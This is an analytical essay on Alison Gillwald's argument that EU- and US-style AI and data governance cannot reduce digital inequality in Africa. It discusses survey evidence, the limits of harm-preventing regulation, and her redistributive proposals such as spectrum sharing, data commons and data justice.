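# Alison Gillwald's critique of Global North AI governance frameworks in Africa

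## Gillwald's work and her account of digital inequality

Alison Gillwald is a South African scholar of communications policy and the founding director of Research ICT Africa, a think tank that studies digital policy and regulation. Her view of artificial intelligence builds on her argument that digital inequality grows as more people come online, because they connect on very different terms. Most rules for data and AI try to prevent harms such as breaches of privacy. Gillwald accepts that these rules are necessary but thinks they cannot produce fair results when people differ so much in their ability to use the technology or protect themselves from it.

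Gillwald came to the subject as a regulator. According to her Research ICT Africa biography, she set up the policy department of South Africa's first independent broadcasting regulator in 1995. President Mandela then appointed her to the founding council of the telecommunications regulator, which implemented the 1996 law that opened the mobile market. Her later writing on AI reflects this background in its focus on who gets access, at what price and in what sort of market. She has also led a team advising the African Union Commission on data policy, and advised the South African government during its G20 presidency in 2025. The Tech Policy Press profile *Alison Gillwald* lists her as Research ICT Africa's Emeritus Distinguished Fellow.

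Gillwald makes most of the argument in short pieces that she wrote alone. They include a November 2018 essay on missing data in TechCentral and three essays from 2019, *4IR in SA is too important* (BusinessLIVE, July), *Fourth Industrial Revolution no quick fix* (August) and *Addressing SA's extreme digital inequality* (October). The fullest statement is Gillwald (2024), a chapter in the civil-society publication Global Information Society Watch. She wrote the main survey report, *A demand-side view of mobile internet from 10 African countries* (2019), with Onkokame Mothobi, and a 2022 background paper for UN Women, *Gendered Nature of Digital Inequality*, with her colleague A. Partridge. Research ICT Africa also publishes much work on the theme by other writers. That work draws on the same surveys as hers, so its agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

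### From "fourth industrial revolution" to digital inequality paradox

The older term for the problem was the "digital divide", the gap between people with a connection and people without one. The Centre for International Governance Innovation's *Beyond Access* (2017) argued that more broadband would not by itself reduce digital inequality in Africa. In September of that year the think tank Research ICT Africa posted a presentation, *From digital divide to digital inequality* (2017), subtitled "the connectivity paradox". In April 2019 its *WSIS 2019* (2019) stated that "paradoxically, as more people are connected, digital inequality is increasing."

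In a July 2019 essay, Gillwald used the phrase "digital inequality paradox" to criticise the South African government's embrace of the "fourth industrial revolution", a label for AI, robotics, drones and blockchain that Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum had promoted since 2016. President Cyril Ramaphosa had announced a commission on it, and a report that the consultancy Accenture prepared for the communications department projected R5 trillion in value and 4 million jobs within a decade. Gillwald objected in part that the report did not show how it reached these figures. About 700,000 young South Africans entered the job market each year, she argued, and absorbing them would take economic growth of around 10%, while the forecast for 2021 was 2.1%.

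Gillwald also objected that the report took for granted the conditions it named for the boom: better connectivity, functioning markets, effective regulation and digital skills. South African policy had been failing to deliver these, to different degrees, for 25 years. In October she extended the criticism to policy models designed by international consultants, which assume mature, competitive markets, capable institutions and an educated, healthy population. Half of South Africans at the time did not have even basic access, and people who were "barely online" could only consume. She complained that the new agenda drew money and attention away from dull unfinished work, such as connecting public buildings (five years overdue) and releasing radio spectrum (a decade late), though she did not oppose the technology or borrowing good practice from abroad. In March 2020 she applied the same reasoning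 to a more popular measure, arguing in *Digital equality* (Gillwald, 2020) that free "lifeline" data would not reduce digital inequality either.

The meaning of the phrase has shifted slightly. In 2019, the paradox was that adding new technology such as AI to an unequal society makes the inequality worse. The 2024 chapter keeps that claim and adds that inequality has risen as more people have come online and as some of them have learned to use digital services more productively. Either claim could be true without the other, and they call for different evidence.

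### How unequal connection becomes unequal treatment

Two traders in the same town might both count as internet users but use the internet very differently. One buys data in tiny prepaid amounts and goes online with a cheap phone when she can afford to. The other has a laptop, a degree and a monthly data plan. The first sends messages and scrolls through social media, while the second takes orders, banks and finds suppliers. Even without AI, unequal connection combines with unequal money and schooling to produce unequal use.

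Platforms build what Gillwald calls digital intelligence from the traces that users leave. People shut out of online finance, platform work and digital production leave few traces, so they barely appear in the data. Automated systems that learn from this data represent them badly or not at all. Gillwald singles out Black women as the people whom algorithmic decisions most often miss or discriminate against. Each new technology repeats this process and adds to the exclusion that earlier ones produced.

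Her evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the late ones. Household surveys document unequal connection and use in some detail, but the chapter reports no error rates or tests of particular systems to show that missing data leads to discriminatory decisions. The claim is plausible, but a person can be absent from a dataset without being badly treated by a system, and the reverse. Her remedy is also in some tension with her account of platforms. Citing her UN Women paper with Partridge, Gillwald writes that the primary way to deal with bias in giant datasets is to get marginalised groups onto the basic digital infrastructure, so that the data represent them better. Yet the same chapter describes users as "unwitting data subjects" of platforms that extract as much from them as they can, so better representation would also expose these groups to more extraction.

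The pandemic is a clearer example of her argument because the harm did not involve an algorithm. During lockdowns, existing inequality got worse for the billions of people who could not move work, school and welfare payments online as others did.

Gillwald describes digital inequality as intersectional, meaning that the worst-off are those who face several inequalities at once, of class, race and gender, and in some countries of ethnicity, caste or religion. Surveys measure these indirectly, through location, age, income and education. She therefore criticizes studies that compare all men with all women, arguing that poverty, lack of education and unemployment explain the difficulty of getting online far better than sex alone.

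### The After Access surveys

Research ICT Africa has surveyed households about communications since 2004. These "demand-side" surveys ask people directly, including people who are offline, instead of relying on companies' records. In the 2011/12 round, internet use was 15.5% across ten African countries, according to *Internet going mobile*.

The 2017–18 survey round was the largest. Research ICT Africa's *After Access* (2019) reports that the think tank and its partner institutes in Latin America and Asia covered 22 countries. *Access and Affordability in Africa*, a 2018 slide deck by Chair and Rey Moreno, describes the survey when it included 16 countries. It consisted of 28,900 face-to-face interviews with nationally representative samples of people aged 15 to 65, with a margin of error of three percentage points. The African report that Gillwald wrote with Mothobi covered Ghana, Kenya,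 Lesotho, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda. Of these countries, South Africa was the only one with more than half its population online.

In her 2024 chapter, Gillwald writes that the next survey round covered eight African countries in 2023, but Research ICT Africa's *After Access 2022 survey* lists seven: Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda. Seven is the safer figure, since a mailing-list message from Gillwald (2022), *new After Access report from RIA*, shows that eight were planned. Interviewers visited at least 1,000 households in each country and questioned one randomly chosen person per household. A separate survey covered very small businesses. The results appear in slides for the African School on Internet Governance, AfriSIG's *After Access 2022-2023* (2024). Overall, 38% of people were online. The table shows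 how far men were ahead of women, and city dwellers ahead of rural people, in internet access.

| Country | Gender gap 2012 | 2018 | 2022 | Urban–rural gap 2012 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 91% | 41% | 27% | 78% | 76% | 42% |
| Kenya | 60% | 36% | 23% | −1% | 146% | 58% |
| South Africa | 36% | 16% | 2% | 57% | 45% | 23% |
| Nigeria | 48% | 59% | 54% | 40% | 74% | 75% |
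| Uganda | 116% | 29% | 57% | 125% | 148% | 110% |
| Ethiopia | 106% | no survey | 52% | 289% | no survey | 167% |

Figures above 100% only make sense as relative gaps. Uganda's 116% means that the share of men online in 2012 was a little over twice the share of women. Relative gaps can change sharply when few people are online, so some of these figures are only rough indications. Kenya's urban–rural gap goes from −1% to 146% and then to 58%, which seems to reflect a change in sampling or definitions rather than a real change in internet use.

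What people did online matters more to Gillwald's argument. Among internet users, 97% of both men and women used social networks. Far fewer did anything likely to earn or save money: 29% of men and 22% of women dealt with government services, and 19% of men and 15% of women worked online. These differences held even in South Africa, where the gender gap in access had almost closed. Small businesses were also less likely to use the internet for the business than to have a smartphone for it: 5% compared with 26% in Ethiopia, 22% with 47% in Ghana, and 38% with 65% in South Africa.

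AfriSIG's slides report that rural women face greater disadvantages than other groups of women. But most of the published numbers split people by sex or by location, not both, so they illustrate the intersectional claim without measuring how the disadvantages combine. Better support comes from Afrobarometer, an independent African survey network that interviewed 53,444 people in 39 countries between late 2021 and mid-2023. *Africa's digital divide is closing* (van Wyk-Khosa, Ndumbu and Krönke, 2025) uses this data to report that 51% of men and 43% of women owned a smartphone, a much smaller gap than the one between people with post-secondary education (85%) and people with no formal schooling (17%). The newer After Access Gender Study examines women's experience through more than 1,000 interviews and focus groups in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Uganda, according to ITU's *Beyond the Access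 Gap*. It compares adolescent girls, teachers, health workers and women in collectives or businesses of their own.

### What a SIM card cannot count

Most government figures on digital access come from mobile operators, which report active SIM cards to regulators, who pass the totals to the United Nations. Most customers in Africa prepay, and a count of prepaid SIMs does not show who uses them. Gillwald reported in a TechCentral essay that people in seven African countries had two SIMs on average, so a hundred subscriptions may represent fifty people. A second SIM might get a signal where the first had none, offer cheaper calls, or include a period of free social networking. The totals also do not show how many users are women or how many are poor, and they leave out people who are offline.

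She treats this as a failure of governance because the right policy depends on the missing detail. In the 2022 round, people without internet access in Ethiopia, Nigeria and South Africa mostly said they did not know how to use it, while in Ghana, Kenya and Uganda the main obstacle was the lack of a suitable device. Training would help in the first group of countries and cheaper phones in the second. Subscription totals do not show which obstacle people face, and they make it easy to keep building networks. In 2018 Gillwald noted that networks in many countries already covered 60% to 80% of the population while fewer than 20% of people were online.

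When countries have no data of their own, industry estimates become the default evidence, even though they need not meet national statistical standards. The Accenture report's unexplained figure of 4 million jobs is an example of the risk. In October 2019 Gillwald wanted digital data gathered as part of South Africa's national statistics. By 2024 she was also saying that donors had moved money from measuring inequality to the governance of data and algorithms, which means AI governance competes for funding with the collection of evidence it would need.

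Data2X's *Lack of data on ICT access, skills, and leadership* also describes the shortage, citing a 2019 finding that Africa has some of the lowest levels of digital data broken down by sex. Afrobarometer asks about phones, computers and frequency of internet use in far more African countries than After Access covers, so the slides' description of After Access as the "only" nationally representative household survey of digital access and use across several African countries is too strong. After Access adds detail on what people do online and what stops them.

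### Does inequality actually rise?

Whether the paradox holds depends on how inequality is measured. If people are classed only as online or offline, the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality, equals the share of people offline, so it can only fall as connection spreads. The variance, another common measure of spread, is the online share multiplied by the offline share, so it rises until half the population is connected. As the online share goes from 15.5% in 2011/12 to 38% in 2022, the Gini falls from about 0.85 to 0.62, while the variance rises from 0.13 to 0.24. The countries differ between the two years, so this comparison is only an illustration.

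Gillwald plainly means more than that. Her claim has real content only if inequality rises in how people use the internet or in what they get out of it. In a weak version of the claim, inequality among users grows simply because the latecomers are poorer and have worse phones, and nobody has lost anything. The strong version is that well-equipped users pull further ahead in income or opportunities because of the technology.

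The evidence on access is mixed but, on balance, counts against her account. Gender gaps shrank steadily in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, but not in Nigeria, where the urban–rural gap also nearly doubled. Uganda's gender gap widened again after 2018. Van Wyk-Khosa and colleagues found that frequent internet use across 34 countries rose from 32% to 45% between 2016/18 and 2021/23, though some gaps between countries widened. Frequent use rose from 57% to 81% in Mauritius but had reached only about 10% in Madagascar by 2021/23, so the gap between them grew from at most 57 percentage points to about 70.

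The paradox depends on whether gaps in use and its rewards have grown, but most of the published figures cover only one point in time. They show a large gap in 2022 but not whether it was smaller before, so it is well established that the gap persists but not that it is growing. Gillwald's own chapter contains a tension on this point. It states that data-driven technologies have made inequality worse over two decades, but it also says "we don't know" whether digital technologies have contributed to the UN's development goals, because nobody has collected the baseline data.

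The newest survey round, described in Research ICT Africa's *After Access surveys* (2026), will provide a better test. It covers Kenya and Rwanda and includes the series' first questions on AI, covering how often people use it, what they use it for, and how competent they feel. By June 2026 interviewers had finished in Kenya and were still working in Rwanda, with the data due later in the year. The AI answers can only set a baseline. But Kenya was also in the 2022 round, so researchers will be able to check whether online work and other ways of earning money online have since spread beyond the educated and the better-off, or whether newer users are still mostly on social media.

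## Why she thinks preventing harm is not enough

Gillwald turned her account of inequality into an argument about law in *Equitable Data Governance In The Age Of AI*, a 2024 policy brief for the T20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20 group of large economies. She wrote it with Carla Rodrigues and Mariana Rielli of Data Privacy Brasil, Jai Vipra of IT for Change and Jamie Fuller of Research ICT Africa. The brief uses the word "negative" for rules that prevent rights violations through compliance duties and penalties. It says this approach is necessary but "alone cannot produce just results". Gillwald's chapter from the same year makes the same argument, sometimes in the same words.

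### The rules in question

AI ethics principles are the weakest of these rules. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted a set in 2019, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, followed in 2021. Both are non-binding lists of values such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Arias González, Rodríguez and Mishra observe in *Collective Data Protection* that such international frameworks leave protecting people to national privacy laws. A country whose privacy law does not work therefore gets little from endorsing the principles.

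The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is binding and sets duties according to how much harm a use of AI could do. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk uses, including hiring, exam marking and credit scoring, if the developer manages the risks, trains the system on suitable data, keeps records and makes human oversight possible. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines, and most other software faces no new duties. A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But those rules do not apply yet, because an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

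The United States has no federal counterpart. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the most substantial federal attempt to regulate AI, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*, but President Trump revoked it soon after taking office. *Why Trump's New AI Action Plan Spells Trouble for the Global South* (Javed, 2025) summarises Trump's 2025 plan as combining deregulation at home with the export of American technology to allies. At state level, California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Trump signed an order in December 2025 to challenge such state and city laws, as QOSHE's *Trump AI Order Another Betrayal of Fundamental Human Rights* (2025) reported.

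### How European rules reach African law

African lawmakers have borrowed mainly from Europe. In what scholars call the Brussels effect, foreign companies follow EU rules to keep selling in Europe, and foreign governments copy those rules. African lawmakers have most often copied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law. Arias González and colleagues, citing the World Bank, count over 20 African countries that have since passed or drafted similar laws. Ethiopia's new law closely mirrors the GDPR, and Uganda adopted "legitimate interest" as a ground for companies to process data without consent. Arias González and colleagues also list South Africa, but its 2013 act predates the GDPR, so any European influence on it came from earlier law. Ferracane, González and van der Marel (2024), in *The Brussels effect in Africa*, see the same influence in most of the continent,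 but add that several countries restrict the movement of data abroad more tightly, as China does.

AI law may follow the same pattern. Kenya's and Ethiopia's draft AI laws both adopt the EU's risk-based approach, according to Stuff's *AI regulation in Africa* (2026), an article by two law scholars. Researchers disagree about how far the approach will spread, and two draft laws are too few to settle the question. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* predicts that it will spread. Almada, in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, expects the Act to be adopted less readily abroad than the GDPR, because it depends on features peculiar to the EU legal system.

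Some critics object to this borrowing on cultural grounds. Chatham House thinks African states may follow the AI Act to reach European markets, and regards the EU's approach as paternalism that imposes individualist values on communal societies. Boshe and Goberna Caride, in *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order in Africa*, report a similar worry among scholars about copying the GDPR without adapting it to local conditions. Gillwald's complaint is mostly about money and institutions. Someone who cannot afford the bus fare to the regulator's office gains little from a right to challenge a bank's decision, whether or not people in her culture value individual rights.

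### The argument step by step

Lawyers often sort human rights into three generations. The first covers civil and political rights such as free speech, voting and privacy. The second covers economic and social rights such as education and health care, and the third covers collective rights such as the right to development. The T20 Brasil brief starts from the claim that AI governance protects the first generation and neglects the second, even though people cannot fully use their civil rights without schooling, health and an adequate income.

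This description of the ethics principles is too simple. UNESCO's text has whole chapters on education, health and labour, and the OECD's first principle is inclusive growth. But nobody has to act on these principles, a criticism Gillwald had made two years earlier in *Data Justice Policy Brief* (Gillwald, Howson and colleagues, 2022), written for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. She and her colleagues complained that voluntary codes lack outside audits and that their drafters consult experts more than the people affected. They thought such codes useful alongside enforceable law, but warned that without that law, powerful interests can use the codes to avoid being held to account.

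Privacy law has another gap. It covers only data about identifiable people, so hardly any rules apply once a company has anonymised its data. The T20 Brasil brief gives the example of environmental and spatial data, which governments use to plan housing and control air quality. A neighbourhood without air sensors can lose out even though no one's privacy has suffered. The 2022 brief adds that one person's record is worth almost nothing until a company combines it with millions of others. Control over their own records therefore gives people no hold on the profits.

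Those profits are unevenly spread. Both briefs cite a 2019 UN estimate that companies in the United States and China held over 90% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, while Africa and Latin America together held 1%. The figure is old, and market value is a poor measure of what users gain from a service, but the gap is very large. Harms are uneven too. Gillwald writes in her chapter that privacy breaches and online abuse happen everywhere but hurt some people much more than others. At the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #71 Advancing Rights-Respecting AI Governance and Digital Inclusion* (2025), she said that in Africa, where over half the population is offline, the collective harms come primarily from exclusion. This matters for her case because a rule against harmful data processing doesn't apply when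 nobody has processed any data.

Gillwald also argues that many people who have rights on paper cannot exercise them online, and often cannot offline either. In 2022 she and her colleagues applied this argument to the GDPR, which other countries have adopted even where neither the institutions nor the public can use it effectively. They wrote that this results in a "hierarchy of data protection", in which people in rich countries are better protected than everyone else under similar laws.

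Preventing harm ultimately depends on regulators. Khusoko (2026) quotes Mukelani Dimba of South Africa's Information Regulator as saying that it has about 100 staff for more than three million organisations that process data, or roughly 30,000 organisations per employee. Foreign companies are even harder to regulate. Gillwald writes that enforcement across borders is impossible without global cooperation, for which most developing countries lack the institutional capacity. The 2022 brief describes remote workers who label data for AI systems. They may serve dozens of clients around the world in a day through a platform based in another country, and it is unclear whose law protects them.

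"Impossible" is too strong, though. Nigeria's competition and consumer regulator fined Meta $220 million in July 2024, partly over its handling of Nigerians' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. But Nigeria is one of Africa's largest markets, so companies have reason to stay on good terms with it, while they might ignore a smaller country.

These steps amount to two arguments, and only the second shows that preventing harm is not enough. The first is that people cannot use their rights and regulators cannot enforce them. The obvious remedy for that is legal aid and more staff, which would make negative regulation work better. The second is that people are excluded, and even perfect enforcement would not bring anyone online, put a neighbourhood on the map or give a farmer a share in the value of pooled data.

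In both arguments, Gillwald wants to keep the protections and add to them, not to have fewer rules. The American think tank ITIF also thinks that EU-style rules suit poorer countries badly, but for the opposite reason. In *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), it objects that the rules burden companies and restrict the use of data.

### What she says about the EU Act and US policy

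Gillwald's main texts rarely discuss particular AI laws. Neither the T20 brief nor her 2024 chapter names any American law or the EU AI Act, which EU governments gave final approval in May 2024. The brief does warn that reforms designed in the Global North may turn out differently if countries elsewhere "merely" import them. It also describes a future in which no global institution enforces the current frameworks outside the EU. Her February 2026 essay, *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance*, attacks American obstruction in the G20 but does not discuss American AI law. Her most direct comments on EU legislation are in the co-written 2022 brief, which deals with the GDPR and with rules on digital markets and data.

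Applying her criticism to the AI Act is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. The Act works through compliance duties and fines, but the description of its aims fits less well. *The Pitfalls* argues that the Act moved away from the GDPR's focus on rights, and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes education, employment and public benefits, which are areas covered by second-generation rights. But the Act regulates the software that marks an exam or screens a benefit claim, rather than providing the school or the benefit.

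Gillwald's criticism does not fit American federal policy well, because that policy contains very little negative regulation, meaning rules that prevent harm. She considers such rules necessary but not sufficient, so by her own standard federal policy lacks these rules as well as the measures needed beyond them.

### A credit score for four adults in ten

An invented example shows the difference between correcting a system and extending it to more people. In a town of 1,000 adults, half of them women, 250 men and 150 women have mobile-money records. A lender trains a credit-scoring system on those records and refuses anyone without a score. Of the people with records, 70% would repay a loan, compared with 50% of those without. Among those with records, the system identifies 80% of the men who would repay but only 60% of the women who would, perhaps because most of its training data came from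 men.

An EU-style audit would look for exactly this kind of bias. Suppose the lender then fixes it completely.

| People who would repay | Number | Approved before audit | Approved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with records | 175 | 140 | 140 |
| Women with records | 105 | 63 | 84 |
| Men without records | 125 | 0 | 0 |
| Women without records | 175 | 0 | 0 |

The audit gets loans for 21 more women, which is a good reason to have audits. In the lender's own data, men and women now do equally well. In the town as a whole, 47% of the men who would repay get a loan but only 30% of the women, because most of the women have no records. The gap between people with and without records has also grown, from 72.5 to 80 percentage points. A fairness measure that worked has therefore produced a small version of Gillwald's digital inequality paradox.

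If women made up half of the mobile-money users, the gender gap would disappear after the audit, but the 600 people without records would still get nothing. The lender cannot simply collect better data on them, because nobody has lent to them and so nobody knows who would repay. Someone would have to pay for trial loans or find another sign of reliability, such as electricity payments. Some of the 600 may also prefer to stay out of the data, and the 2022 brief includes a right to remain invisible.

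### Objections

The EU Act imposes two useful duties that bear on people missing from the data. Training data must be representative, and lenders that use credit scoring must assess its effect on fundamental rights, including which groups it is likely to affect. But the Act judges whether data is representative by the people on whom the developer intends to use the system, so a lender that offers its product only to mobile-money customers can pass with data on the 400. If it offers the product to all adults, an auditor has grounds to object, and the lender's cheapest fix is to narrow the offer. The impact assessment might record that 600 people get no score, but it would not oblige anyone to serve them. *The European Union's AI Act*, a critical chapter on the law, also argues that the Act leaves key regulatory tasks largely to AI providers, without adequate oversight or ways for people to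 seek redress.

It is also unfair to judge the AI Act alone, since the EU has other laws for market power. Gillwald and her co-authors acknowledged this in 2022, describing how the Digital Markets Act lets drivers and traders take their data away from large platforms, and how the draft Data Act would do something similar for owners of connected devices. They answered that a driver can do very little with only their own data, and that these rights end once the platform has pooled and anonymised it. They wanted rights for groups, such as all the ride-hail drivers in a city. I find the objection to judging the AI Act alone fairly convincing for Europe, where the laws work together, but much less so for a country that copies the AI Act without the others.

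Ranking by risk may especially suit a regulator with few staff. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers defends the approach in general but criticises how the EU Act carries it out. If 1% of South Africa's three million data processors did something high-risk, the Information Regulator could concentrate on those 30,000. Each employee would then have 300 to oversee instead of 30,000, though even that would be unmanageable. Gillwald's argument doesn't rule out this approach, but she could reply that the ranking covers only systems in use, so it leaves out people whom no system serves, however serious the consequences for them.

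The shortage of capacity is also a problem for Gillwald's own proposals. Making companies share data or opening up a market takes economists, engineers and lawyers, probably more of them than handling privacy complaints does. A government that cannot get a foreign platform to answer a complaint will also struggle to make it share its data.

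## The redistributive alternatives she proposes

Gillwald wants governments to keep the existing protections and add what she calls positive regulation, which means intervening to spread access and benefits more evenly. Much of this is economic regulation, which deals with prices, competition and ownership rather than individual rights. For example, a regulator might make a dominant phone company rent its towers to a newcomer, even if the company has violated nobody's rights.

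Gillwald sets out her alternatives in most detail in Research ICT Africa's 2023 submission to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy that governments adopted in 2024. She wrote the submission with 14 colleagues. The table combines its proposals with those in her 2024 chapter and the two co-written briefs.

| Instrument | Who would act | On what | Who should gain |
|---|---|---|---|
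| Affordable broadband and spectrum | Telecoms regulators | Idle radio frequencies, towers, wholesale prices | People in areas that big operators neglect |
| Access to data | Governments and regulators | Official datasets and data that companies hold | Planners, researchers, local firms |
| Data portability | Lawmakers | Platforms' records of work and trade | Drivers, traders and others who want to switch |
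| Preferential procurement | Government buyers | Public contracts | Disadvantaged groups and very small businesses |
| Competition rules | Competition authorities | Data hoarding by dominant platforms | New firms and their customers |
| Data commons | Trusts and cooperatives | Pooled data | The communities that the data describes |
| Public statistics | National statistical offices | Household surveys | People missing from company records |

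### How the instruments would work

The telecoms proposals are the most practical. Mobile operators often hold the right to a radio frequency across a whole country but build networks only where they can make money. Gillwald and her colleagues propose a "use it or share it" rule, which would let a village network transmit on a frequency that the licence holder leaves idle there. They would also simplify licences for small operators, give them access to the big networks at cost, and reserve some spectrum for free public use in places such as schools. They oppose high auction fees, which bring the treasury a windfall but slow network construction and raise prices. They would abolish taxes on social media, mobile money and cheap smartphones.

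Many countries already make operators pay into a fund for connecting unprofitable areas. The submission describes these funds as largely unsuccessful. It suggests spending the money on digital skills instead, or having operators and platforms contribute data rather than cash. Governments could then use the data for planning, if necessary six months after the companies have used it commercially.

Portability matters most to people who work through platforms. A driver with a good rating on one app starts with no record on another, so a right to take ratings and work history along would make it easier to leave. One driver's records are of little use alone, so the submission also supports letting workers move their data collectively into a data commons, a shared store that a trust or cooperative could run for them. Gillwald and colleagues noted in 2022 that an Indian government committee had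 recommended a similar community right.

Procurement is the least developed of the proposals. Gillwald names it in her chapter, the T20 brief and the submission, but mostly as a list item. The submission adds only that buying from very small businesses might encourage them to register formally. A government that reserved AI contracts for local firms would have to decide what counts as local, since a Nairobi company that resells an American model might qualify while adding little value.

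In the T20 Brasil brief, Gillwald and her co-authors recommend that competition authorities in different countries act together against dominant companies. They also want compulsory data sharing and enforceable "data minimisation", which means collecting no more data than a service needs. These two aims conflict, because companies that collect less have less to share. A regulator could sometimes satisfy both, for example by having a company publish traffic totals for each neighbourhood and delete the records of individual journeys.

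### Data justice as guidance for governments

Gillwald groups these measures under data justice, which the scholar Linnet Taylor defined in 2017 as "fairness in the way people are made visible, represented and treated" through the digital data they produce. Taylor's definition covers a woman who is invisible to lenders because she has no payment records, but it does not mention who profits from data. In the submission, Gillwald and her colleagues also argue that the people the data comes from should share in its economic and social value.

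With Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University, Gillwald co-led a Global Partnership on AI project to make the idea usable by governments. Its main guide for officials is *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), by Leslie, Katell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. Gillwald was one of their supervisors, so the guide does not represent her views alone. Twelve organisations from Africa, Asia, the Americas and Oceania assessed the ideas and contributed cases, and the team revised the draft after a public consultation.

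Leslie and colleagues think the meaning of data justice depends on context, so instead of a single definition they offer six "pillars": power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge. Officials are meant to ask questions under each pillar at every stage of a policy, from setting the agenda to evaluating the results. A ministry planning a digital identity card, for instance, might ask who will control the database (power), who cannot get a card (access), whether the categories on the form fit the people filling it in (identity), and whether those people had any say in the design (participation).

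A ministry could answer these questions carefully without changing anything. The 2022 brief from the same project is more demanding. Its ten recommendations include making dominant platforms share data and giving workers part of the money platforms make from their data. Both documents are only advice, so unless governments write them into law, they have the same weakness Gillwald sees in voluntary ethics codes.

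### Is data a public good?

In her chapter, Gillwald argues that data is a public good, like street lighting. Such a good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop others from using it. Companies and governments do lock data away, but they need technology or law to do so, and she concludes that exclusion is not an inherent feature of data. Regulators can therefore require open access, as they do with free-to-air public broadcasting.

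Economists accept that data is non-rival but not that it is non-excludable. In *Valuing Data*, Coyle, Kay and colleagues (2020) describe data as non-rival but call it a club good when the holder can restrict access, as a subscription channel does. The Nuffield Foundation's *Value of data summary report* (2020) also treats excludability as variable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes data as "partially excludable".

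The economists are right about this. A radio signal reaches anyone with a receiver unless the broadcaster encrypts it, but a platform's records stay on its own servers unless the company releases them, and it usually takes a law to make that happen. Two texts Gillwald co-wrote are more careful than her chapter, although the T20 Brasil brief makes the same claim as the chapter. *The Governance of Global Digital Public Goods*, a 2019 paper by Gillwald and van der Spuy marked as work in progress, calls the internet an "impure" public good. The 2022 brief states that data "can be made non-excludable", and that regulators decide how excludable it should be. Privacy law makes data more excludable, and open-data law makes it less so.

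The case for wider access still holds because it depends only on the first property. Copying an existing dataset costs almost nothing, so when a company withholds it from a useful project, a benefit is lost and nobody saves much money. *Data for Inclusion* (2025) cites a 2020 model by the economists Jones and Tonetti in which allowing data to be reused brings increasing returns. Coyle and Diepeveen (2021), in *Creating and governing social value from data*, add that market prices do not properly reflect data's effect on social welfare, including the benefits of combining datasets.

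But someone still has to collect the data. Suppose a ride-hailing company spends $1 million a year on traffic data that earns it $1.5 million, and ten cities could each save $200,000 a year with a copy. If the company keeps the data private, the cities miss out on $2 million a year in savings. But if a sharing law also gives copies to the company's rivals, its earnings from the data might fall to $900,000, which is less than the data costs to collect. The company would then stop collecting it, and the cities would get nothing the following year.

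The six-month delay proposed in the 2023 submission is one way around this problem, but it suits some data better than others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* estimates that text for training language models loses half its value in about seven years, so a six-month delay would reduce its value by only about 5%. Six-month-old traffic data would still help a city plan bus routes, but not manage current congestion.

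Excludability can even help Gillwald's cause. She wants public data to bring "preferential commercial benefits for marginalised groups". To charge Google while giving a local start-up free access, a government must be able to refuse Google access. The submission acknowledges that open data mostly benefits powerful companies unless governments intervene. Some communities also want to keep outsiders away from their data, and they need the power to exclude them. According to a local organisation that contributed to Leslie and colleagues' guide, a New Zealand tribunal agreed with Māori claimants in 2021 that Māori data is a *taonga*, or treasure.

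Gillwald's second economic argument, which she and van der Spuy take from the legal scholar Brett Frischmann, is about how governments value resources. An auction shows what a phone company will pay for a frequency but not what a rural clinic could do with a free connection. They call these "supply-side" and "demand-side" value, and want governments to give demand-side value more weight for both spectrum and data. They admit, following Frischmann, that economists have a much weaker theory of commons than of markets. This is also a practical problem, because a regulator who turns down a $50 million bid has to justify the decision with some estimate of what the clinic's connection is worth.

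### Redistribution as a right

Gillwald treats redistribution as something governments owe people, which ties her economic proposals to human rights. The T20 brief first recommends that the G20 promote economic and collective rights in data governance alongside privacy and free expression. For a ride-hail driver, privacy law might stop the company from publishing her home address. An economic right would let her take her ratings to a competitor, and a collective right would give all the drivers in her city access to their pooled trip records. The drivers could use those records to check how the company sets pay or to start a cooperative.

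Gillwald argues that civil rights depend on economic ones, but the reverse is also true, because drivers will struggle to bargain over pooled data if the company can track whoever organises them. The submission therefore lists a right to benefit from one's data alongside rights to access it, to be properly represented in it or stay out of it, and to take part in governing it.

Deciding who should exercise a collective right is harder. Drivers may have a union, but the farmers of a region may have no organisation, and a government may claim to speak for everyone. Gillwald and her co-authors warned in 2022 that states could use national control of data to increase their power over citizens without giving them any benefit. A right to benefit also does not settle the amount. Drivers with a recognised right to a share of the profits would still have to negotiate whether it was 1% or 30%.

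### Why one country cannot do it alone

A small country that orders a global platform to share its data may lose the service. The T20 paper warns that without coordination, large companies can force countries into a race to have the weakest rules. Countries face the same difficulty with tax, because a platform can earn money in a country where it has no office. The submission puts developing countries' losses from profit-shifting by digital platforms at over $500 billion a year. The problem is real, but that figure seems too high, since it is close to common estimates for all multinationals worldwide.

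Gillwald and van der Spuy also argue that cybersecurity and data protection are only as effective as their weakest link, which gives rich countries a selfish reason to pay for better regulators in poorer ones. But they are wary of such help because donors have often used it to export their own policies.

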